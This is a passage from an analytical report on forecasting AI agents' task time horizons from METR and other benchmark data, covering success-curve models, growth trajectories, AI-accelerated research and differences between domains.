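Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers often use to model survival. It has an extra parameter, κ, that lets the hazard rate change:

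S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, like that of a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For METR's human baseliners, it was about 0.37. More capable models failed less often overall, but κ showed no clear trend, which is another sign that the shape of the curve stays much the same as models improve.

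Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), writing that agents probably don't have a half-life. Their success rates are better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. With a κ of 0.6, for example, an agent succeeds on about 20% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 6% that the constant-hazard model predicts, but its 99% horizon is much shorter than under that model.

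The next table applies the three curves to an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The last column shows how much later the 99% horizon would reach a work-month than the 50% horizon, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Delay at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| Logistic, with a fivefold gap at 80% | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 28 months |
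| Weibull, with κ = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 37 months |

Depending on the curve used, an agent would complete work-month tasks with 99% success in July 2029, December 2029 or September 2030. The curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17, but the dates differ by only 15 months because horizons grow exponentially. The range could be wider, since Ord puts the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one. That would delay the logistic date by about 16 months, from December 2029 to the spring of 2031.

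We can't tell from the data which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for seven others, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. Ord leans towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Do agents really get safer as they go?

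Ruiqi Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) that METR's success curves don't support the conclusion that an agent that got through the first week of a long project would be less likely to fail in the second. A curve that suggests a falling hazard rate can also arise when the rate is constant within every task but higher in some tasks than in others.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. The agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and eight hours on easy ones. It succeeds on 38% of four-hour tasks. If the hazard rate were the same for every task, doubling the length would square that chance, giving 15% on eight-hour tasks. The agent actually succeeds on 25%, because it still completes 50% of the easy ones. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the hazard rate falls over time, although it is constant within each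 task.

Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao shows that it applies to any logistic horizon curve with β of 1 or less, that is, any whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Nearly all the gaps METR has reported between the two horizons are at least that large. Such a curve is consistent with either constant or rising hazard rates within tasks. Hamilton's results therefore show that the constant-hazard curve is a poor summary of success across tasks, but not how the hazard rate changes within a task.

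Running an agent several times on the same task helps show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent might pass half its runs on tasks of a given length. If those tasks are all equally hard, two runs on the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, two runs will both succeed half the time. The more often runs on the same task agree, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty.

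Zhao uses this to estimate the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. Requiring four successes in a row should therefore cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that the horizon fell by a factor of only about 2.4. In Zhao's model, that means the hazard rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggested.

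But this estimate also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models. Each model worked through a list of steps, either at its original length or at twice that length. In all four experiments, accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. The hazard rate could therefore appear to rise because long tasks are harder from the start, not because agents become more likely to fail as they work.

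The dates for 50% or 80% success depend only on the average success rate at each task length, so none of this changes them. It does affect what to do when an agent fails, because a second attempt is much less useful if the task itself was too hard.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

A more serious challenge to METR's 80% figures is also based on differences in difficulty. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss argues that the figures overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten.

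Moss distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. One is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The other is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length. The second horizon is shorter because an agent that passes the average task 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points on an easier task but lose up to 80 on a harder one. At 50%, these effects balance and the two definitions agree.

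METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. Moss's model gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for an average task and under one minute for a random one. If horizons grow exponentially, Moss expects the 50% horizon to reach a month in September 2028, the 80% horizon for average tasks in February 2029, and the 80% horizon for random tasks in October 2030. The random-task date applies to someone who must delegate whatever work comes up.

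Moss originally said that METR measures the average-task horizon. A commenter from METR replied that its method is closer to the random-task version because it fits the curve to every run on every task, including unusually hard ones. Moss conceded the error but maintained that METR's figure doesn't clearly match either definition.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and agreed that the random-task horizon is the right one to use. That model's 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. If METR records a four-hour task as taking one hour, the task looks extremely hard for its length. The statistician said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from baselines.

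This explanation is persuasive, because Barry's separate correction for noise also lengthens 80% horizons, by around 20%. METR's figures are therefore more likely to be somewhat too short than ten times too long. If they are half as long as they should be, the forecast date at 80% reliability is one doubling time earlier. Moss thought the public data contained too little information about individual baselines to estimate the random-task horizon properly.

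### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

Kwa's note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 if the tasks were independent. METR's 1.1 suite had 228 tasks across all lengths. The tasks would also need to be very short, and METR says short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably.

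Mistakes in the tasks also matter more at a 99% reliability threshold. If 2% of tasks are broken or unfair, even a perfect agent can't score above 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The same mistakes would hardly change the 50% horizon.

Some failures may also be unrelated to task length. Barry tested a success-rate curve capped at 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With this cap, the 99% horizon would be about 1/460 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/200, and no agent, however capable, would have a 99.9% horizon.

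### When is 50% enough?

A 50% success rate can be good enough if checking the result is quick. Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours to do a task and 2 hours to check an agent's attempt, and does the task by hand if the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds half the time, the engineer expects to spend 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 hours, which saves 8 hours. If checking takes 12 hours, the expected time is 22 hours, longer than doing the task without the agent. At 80% success, the agent saves time even with 12 hours of checking.

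If a computer can check the result, the agent can try again after a failure. If the attempts were independent, five tries at 50% each would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If it passes the rest half the time, five tries raise its success rate from 50% to only 66%. More tries can't raise it above 67%, so retries alone would not get GPT-5 to 80% on those tasks.

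Easy checks and retries do not help when a failure does damage before anyone notices it, or when checking takes as much skill as the work itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, raised this objection in May 2026 after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he called a 50% success rate a low bar and argued that a graph based on it does not address reliability at all. He accepted that the 80% graph has the same general shape, but pointed out that there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

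A reader replied that an agent with 50% success on 16-hour tasks is already transformative for developers who review all its output before using it, because they can keep the successes and discard the rest. The same agent would be a disaster, the reader said, for a company that sends the output straight to customers. The reader put the success rate needed for such unsupervised use at between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field.

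When the 50% horizon grows, success rates also rise on tasks that agents could already do some of the time. Marcus is therefore wrong that this growth is no evidence of greater reliability, though he is right that nobody has measured the higher success rates. GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. If success rates follow a logistic curve on which the 80% horizon is one-fifth of the 50% horizon, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would pass about 89% of those tasks. To pass 99%, it would need a 50% horizon of about 470 hours, or nearly three work-months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach that length in early 2028. By that estimate, agents would have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a newcomer a month several months before they reached 99% on two-hour tasks.

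## Will the growth stay exponential?

The projected dates assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. That assumption now matters less for a work-month target, because a work-month is only 2.6 doublings above the 27 hours METR measured in November 2026. For longer targets, small differences in the shape of the curve move the date by years.

### What past horizons can rule out

METR fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential matched the data much better than the other two. A straight line from GPT-2 in 2019 to o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 would give GPT-4 a horizon of more than an hour, but METR measured four or five minutes.

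A logistic curve is harder to rule out. Growth along this S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point halfway up, and levels off at a ceiling. METR rejects it because horizons have shown no sign of slowing. But when the data cover only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagreed. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

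Much of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues measured error. They measured it in units of time, whereas METR fits its line to logarithms, which makes errors count as ratios. Measured in time, missing GPT-5's horizon by half an hour is a far larger error than overestimating GPT-2's a hundredfold, which is off by only about three minutes. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. They acknowledge that their curve and METR's are not directly comparable, and that they tested theirs only on the data they had fitted it to.

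Later models provide a better test. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizon in June 2025 was about two hours, so if the inflection point was then, the ceiling would be roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and 27 hours is far above that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the base model's abilities and one for the gains from training it to reason. They put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. They proved that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last curve levels off. On this view, the steady trend since 2019 came from a series of separate advances and will continue only if there are new ones.

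The 27-hour measurement is consistent with this version. Once both curves are past their inflection points, each can at most double, so the horizon could still grow up to fourfold. From 27 hours, it could reach at most 108 hours, which is less than a work-month. Ge and colleagues did not intend either model as a forecast and consider continued exponential growth plausible.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to the 1.1 data, and they matched the past data about equally well. The straight line in this table represents a constant doubling time, and the other two curves bend upwards.

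| Shape of ability over time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |

The fourth shape, an S-curve, almost never reached a one-month time horizon. Moss made these forecasts before most of the 2026 models came out, so the differences between the dates are more informative than the dates themselves. The choice among the three rising curves moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon by ten months and the date for a 125-year horizon by two and a half years.

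Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date, but the data were so uninformative that the estimated date stayed close to Moss's initial assumption. A commenter from METR objected that including AI models going back to 2019 would rule out some of the shapes, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. When Moss added the older models, the four shapes still scored about the same, though a single smooth curve had trouble fitting a kink around mid-2024. Epoch AI's test against later models distinguished the curves better, but it did not separate the accelerating ones from each other.

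Past horizons therefore rule out linear growth and an early plateau. But we can't tell from them whether the next few doublings will take slightly more or less time than the last few, so forecasters also need a theory of why horizons grow.

### Why would growth be exponential?

The simplest explanation starts with mistakes. Suppose a task has *n* steps and the agent has a probability ε of failing at each one. If the steps are independent and any failure ruins the task, the agent completes it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 50% gives the horizon in steps:

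n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

In the constant-hazard model, counted in steps instead of minutes, a 1% error rate per step gives a horizon of 69 steps. Raising accuracy on each step from 99% to just 99.5% doubles the horizon to 138 steps. If each step takes a person one minute, the horizon goes from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, combine this formula with two regularities. A model's error rate typically falls as a power of its training compute, the computing power used to train it, and labs have been increasing training compute exponentially:

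ε ∝ C^(−k), and C ∝ e^(gt), so n ∝ 1 / ε ∝ e^(kgt)

Here C is compute, t is time, g is the growth rate of compute, and k measures how strongly the error rate depends on compute. The horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (k × g). If k were 0.5, a fourfold increase in compute would halve the error rate and double the horizon.

This explanation fits the exponential shape of the growth but doesn't easily account for its speed. Using a standard estimate of how language models improve with training, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Doubling the horizon every 3.6 months would then require compute to grow about three-million-fold a year. So either errors on agents' tasks must be falling much faster than that estimate implies, or something other than fewer errors per step must be lengthening horizons.

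Steady improvement in recovering from mistakes is one thing that could make the horizon grow faster than exponentially. The formula assumes that any mistake makes the task fail, but agents run tests, read error messages and try again. If an agent has a 1% error rate but fixes 90% of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%. If it learns to fix 95%, its horizon doubles even though it makes just as many mistakes. As the share it fixes approaches 100%, the horizon grows without limit.

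The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful. GPT-5 either always passed or always failed most tasks near its horizon, whereas random slips would have produced more mixed results. It seems more likely that some tasks contained something GPT-5 couldn't do at all.

That pattern fits a rival explanation better, in which training data determine the horizon and task length is only a proxy. A longer task makes more separate demands on the agent, so it is more likely to include one for which the agent has seen too few similar examples. Here ε is the share of demands that the agent has not learned to meet, and horizons grow because labs keep adding relevant data and practice. The mathematics is the same, but the forecast differs because growth would slow once labs could no longer multiply relevant training data at the old rate. Practice on checkable programming problems might also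 do little for agents' horizons on other work.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa said there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. An AI that could do anything people can do would succeed at tasks of every length. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

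The argument leaves open when that happens. It also requires more than matching METR's baseliners, who often failed. The agent would have to succeed on every task that some suitable person could complete.

The trend could also bend upward early, because later doublings of the time horizon may need fewer new skills, in which case each should take less time than the one before. Going from a one-minute horizon to a one-hour horizon takes many new abilities, such as using tools and finding bugs. Going from one year to two may take hardly any, because someone who can plan a year-long project, keep track of it and correct its course can probably manage a two-year project as well.

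Some forecasts depend heavily on how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model that forecasts when an "Automated Coder", an AI that can take over an AI company's coding, will arrive. The model sets the change in difficulty with a parameter called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". Kwa points out that changing this parameter moves the forecast date between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it from.

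A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the next doubling from 27 hours takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes *r* times as long as its predecessor. The time needed for *m* doublings is:

months = 3.6 × (1 − rᵐ) / (1 − r)

The table compares a work-month with 125 work-years, or 250,000 hours. Moss used 125 years as a possible requirement for the Automated Coder.

| Time for each doubling | Work-month | 125 work-years |
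|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last (r = 0.9) | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Constant | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| 10% more than the last (r = 1.1) | September 2027 | Mid-2034 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. Across the table, the forecast date for reaching a horizon of one work-month varies by less than two months, whereas the date for 125 work-years varies by more than five years. Whether growth is superexponential therefore matters much less for month-long projects than for the full automation of software work, unless the curve bends very sharply in the next year.

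### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is largely software work, so agents with longer horizons could help labs build the next agents sooner. The best public evidence that this has started is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

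Progress on AECI, the company's capability index, has been an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

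METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence because it could help other AI developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The steeper trend appears only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

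Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to speed up algorithmic improvement to produce the doubled pace. Overall progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, whose contributions add on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms normally supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If they normally supply two thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

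Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so a threefold speed-up in algorithms requires nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it requires four to nine times as much, then raises the estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with this estimate, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

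Because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's contribution has to grow just to hold progress at twice the old pace. For progress to keep accelerating, AI's contribution has to grow even faster. Cotra thinks this could happen, and that naively extrapolating compounding progress leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, taking the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that a shortage of experiments would block nearly all gains from extra labour. But the shortage could still become the main constraint later, once labour is so plentiful that researchers mostly wait for results.

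Time horizons show no clear sign so far of this doubling in growth rate. If they did start growing 1.9 times as fast as METR's latest estimate, they would double every 1.9 months and reach a work-month around April 2027. This assumption is aggressive because the recent pace may already include some of the acceleration METR found. It also applies one company's index to the whole field.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

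If exponential growth in computing power produced the exponential growth in horizons, horizons should grow more slowly when computing power does. Fogelson and colleagues note that labs can keep increasing their spending exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it, which it has so far. Using more computing power to run a model is a poor substitute for more training, since they report that doing so brings sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

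*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons (range 31% to 71%) and greater computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing today and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the 46% estimate implies that the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 7.8, and horizons would reach a work-month in August 2028 instead of September 2027. Across the full range, that date would fall between the end of 2027 and mid-2029.

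Such an abrupt stop is unlikely, but the calculation understates its effect by treating algorithmic progress as independent of computing power. Labs need computing power for experiments, and Davidson says many new algorithms may work only at larger scales. If so, a stop would slow algorithmic progress as well.

Growth in reinforcement learning compute could slow sooner than growth in total spending. A lab that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that part tenfold while raising the total by only 9%. At a share of 50%, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Labs can therefore expand a new kind of training quickly at first, but once it is a large part of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. If that expansion caused the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, the doubling time should drift back towards seven months.

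METR's latest doubling time shows no clear sign of this drift, but METR changed its task suite, which would make a recent slowdown hard to see. The two-part S-curve from Ge and colleagues is a stricter version of the same idea, because in their model gains from reasoning eventually stop.

### What would tell these cases apart?

The most direct test is to keep measuring horizons on one task suite. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the cases imply:

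| Case | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |
| Steady 3.6-month doubling | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Immediate return to 207 days | 92 hours | 310 hours |
| Two-part S-curve | under 108 hours | under 108 hours |

According to Kwa's note for METR, error bars have normally been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. With errors that large, a measurement in November 2027 could not distinguish 390 hours from 270, or 92 hours from a plateau just above 92. A result near 270 would count against both slow cases. By November 2028 the four cases would be far apart, but distinguishing the fastest two would require tasks that take a person more than a year.

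Other evidence could come sooner. If growth in labs' computing power slows but growth in horizons doesn't, then algorithms, or AI's contribution to improving them, matter more than the 46% estimate implies. If horizon growth slows just as reinforcement learning stops gaining a larger share of training, that would support the view that its growing share caused the recent speed-up.

If Anthropic's pace rose from about twice its old rate to three or four times, that would be much stronger evidence that AI-driven acceleration is compounding, especially if other labs' models showed the same rise. A steady 1.9 times would mean that AI's growing help was only just offsetting harder research problems, or that the company had made a one-off gain.

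Researchers could test the training-data account with short tasks unlike anything that labs train on. If agents with horizons of several days still failed many such one-hour tasks in every run, more practice on familiar software problems would probably help little. Repeated runs would also show whether agents failed because of occasional slips, which better checking could catch, or because they lacked a skill.

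## Do other software datasets and other kinds of work show the same trend?

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially on nearly every set of tasks researchers have tried, usually doubling every two to six months. Horizon lengths vary much more than doubling times. At any given time, the best models' horizon on one kind of work can be a hundred times as long as on another.

Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects. *WeirdML Time Horizons* did the same for unusual machine learning problems. There are three estimates for cybersecurity: one by Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*; one by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*; and one by the UK government's AI Security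 Institute (AISI), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes the widest comparison, using nine existing benchmarks.

| Tasks | Source of human times | Models released | Longest 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Time Horizon 1.0 | Mostly timed attempts | 2019 to early 2025 | 110 minutes | 6.8 months (4.7 for 2024 models) |
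| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 71% timed attempts, 29% estimates | From 2023 | 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | 4.3 months |
| METR, Time Horizon 2 | Mostly estimates | Up to November 2026 | 27 hours | 3.6 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code | Late 2023 to 2024 | 51 minutes | 2.3 months |
| WeirdML | Estimates by language models | June 2023 to February 2026 | 38 hours | 4.8 months |
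| Maths, science questions, competitive programming (METR) | Mixed, many estimated | Up to mid-2025 | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (METR) | Recorded human demonstrations | Up to March 2025 | 40 to 100 times shorter than the row above | Similar to the row above |
| Cybersecurity (Peters) | Estimates made with AI help | 2020 to mid-2025 | 6 minutes | 5 months |
| Cybersecurity (Lyptus) | Ten security professionals took part | From 2024 | About 3 hours | 5.7 months (9.8 since 2019) |
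| Cybersecurity (AISI) | Over a third timed, the rest expert estimates | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 16 minutes at 80% success (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months at 80% success |

A June 2026 study of models answering without written reasoning found that their time horizons grew much more slowly, doubling every 373 days. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as others. Agents doing software work normally write out their reasoning, so the faster rates are more relevant to the forecast.

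### Why SWE-bench Verified looks so fast

Among 2024 models, the horizon on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, against 143 days on METR's own tasks. Both sets consist of software work that a computer can check, so a twofold difference in growth needs explaining. (Passing the automatic tests does not guarantee that a project could use the solution, which is a separate issue.)

The most likely cause is the human time estimates. Contractors sorted the SWE-bench tasks into four ranges, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, by how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues then assigned each range a single time, such as 3.9 minutes for the shortest range and two hours for the one-to-four-hour range.

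METR's baseliners, who did not know the code, then tried six of the tasks. The four from the shortest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the assumed 3.9. The two from the one-to-four-hour range each took between two and three hours, close to the estimate. Getting to know unfamiliar code, like reading instructions, probably lengthens short tasks by a larger proportion than long ones.

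This makes weak models look much weaker on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, while the strongest model is hardly affected:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
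| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Going from 3.9 minutes to two hours takes 4.9 doublings, but on the baseliners' times the same step goes from 33 to 132 minutes, which takes only two. If those six tasks were typical, correcting for this would lengthen the doubling time from 70 days to about 173 days, which is slower than on METR's tasks. Six tasks are too few for a precise correction, especially when four of them range from 8 to 84 minutes. But the timing error is large enough to explain the whole difference, so the 70-day figure is poor evidence that agents were improving faster on real issues than on METR's tasks.

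### WeirdML and its estimated human times

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, points out that few benchmarks report how long their tasks take people. Anyone who wants to calculate a time horizon on another benchmark therefore usually has to estimate these times. WeirdML's creator could not afford to pay people to do its 17 tasks, so he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI help. For every task, each model saw a detailed description and examples of code that had reached various scores, then estimated the time needed to reach each of five scores.

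The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The creator's own estimates for three of the tasks, made before looking at the models' answers, were lower by a factor of three for the lowest score and eight for the highest. The models probably overestimated how long the hardest targets would take, since a person with weeks to spare could find workarounds, such as labelling the data by hand.

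Rescaling all the times to match the creator's estimates makes the horizons three to eight times shorter. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 38 hours to roughly 5 to 13 hours, a range that includes METR's estimate of 12 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* describes this agreement as probably a coincidence. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

WeirdML's creator calculated GPT-5's horizon separately for low and high target scores and found a shorter horizon for the high ones. If human time fully captured difficulty for AI, the two horizons would match. But a task that needs a clever idea and very little code could take a person a day, as could one that needs only a lot of routine code, and an AI model would have a much bigger advantage on the second. Bad time estimates could explain some of the difference, though the creator expects that it would also appear with real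 human timings.

### METR's comparison across domains

For its July 2025 comparison, METR chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same kind of curve as before, adjusting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

For most benchmarks, only a model's overall score is public. In those cases, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take a person one minute, the other half take 16 minutes, and a model scores 50%. Its horizon is four minutes, because its predicted success rate is then as far above 50% on the short tasks as it is below 50% on the long ones.

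When METR tried this shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25%. The shortcut worked less well on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark where success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o4-mini scored high on that benchmark, and the shortcut gave it a much longer horizon than the detailed results supported.

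The human times were often rough. For one set of maths problems, Kwa timed himself. For questions modelled on the AIME, an American maths contest, he estimated how a contestant should divide three hours among 15 questions.

Horizons on competitive programming, maths contests and difficult science questions were similar to those on METR's software tasks. They were also between about 50 and 200 minutes, and doubled every two to six months. The horizon on AIME questions was among the fastest growing, doubling about every three months.

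Time horizons on computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at a similar rate. METR looked at OSWorld, in which agents operate a desktop computer from images of the screen, and WebArena, in which they use websites through a text version of each page. The gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the pace of the time.

The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools could fix much of that quickly, but inaccurate clicks may not explain the short horizons on WebArena. METR was also very uncertain about the OSWorld result, because it had only overall scores and took the human times from the lengths of recorded demonstrations. If the gap were still as large today and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues reported, the horizon for computer use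 would reach a work-month 19 to 24 months after the horizon on METR's tasks. That estimate deserves little weight because the measurements are old.

Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR used a different method for Tesla's driving system and found about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. This is the only case in the study that did not come from a benchmark, so the agreement among the others is weaker evidence of a general trend. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so labs can easily train models to do better on them. People may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. However, a driving system is very different from a language model that writes software, so its slow progress is weak evidence about coding agents.

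### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is closer to METR's tasks, some of which involve it. Peters used five benchmarks whose tasks would take humans an estimated half a second to 25 hours. The time horizon doubled every five months, similar to METR's finding, but the best models' horizon was only six minutes, at a time when o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes on METR's tasks.

Much of this gap may come from how Peters estimated the human times. Peters anchored many of them to times from Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems. In the LessWrong comments, Peters agreed with a reader that those times are hard to compare with other human times, and that this could be a significant reason for the short horizons. *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), a follow-up by Peters, adds that the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, that the models got only one attempt at each task, and that all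 the longer tasks were competition problems.

Lyptus worked with ten security professionals and found a much longer horizon. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours, which is still a quarter of the horizon METR measured for Opus 4.6.

AISI's estimates show how quickly a measured growth rate can change. In November 2025, it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for models released since late 2024 was 4.7 months at 80% success. Leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data for the same success rate and roughly the same period, so models were improving at almost the same pace on both kinds of work.

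Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend because, like METR, it was running out of hard tasks. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

### How much computing power the agent gets

AISI also found that both the horizon and its growth rate depend on how much text an agent may read and write during a task. It had limited agents to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results could be compared over time. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, and the best models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14.

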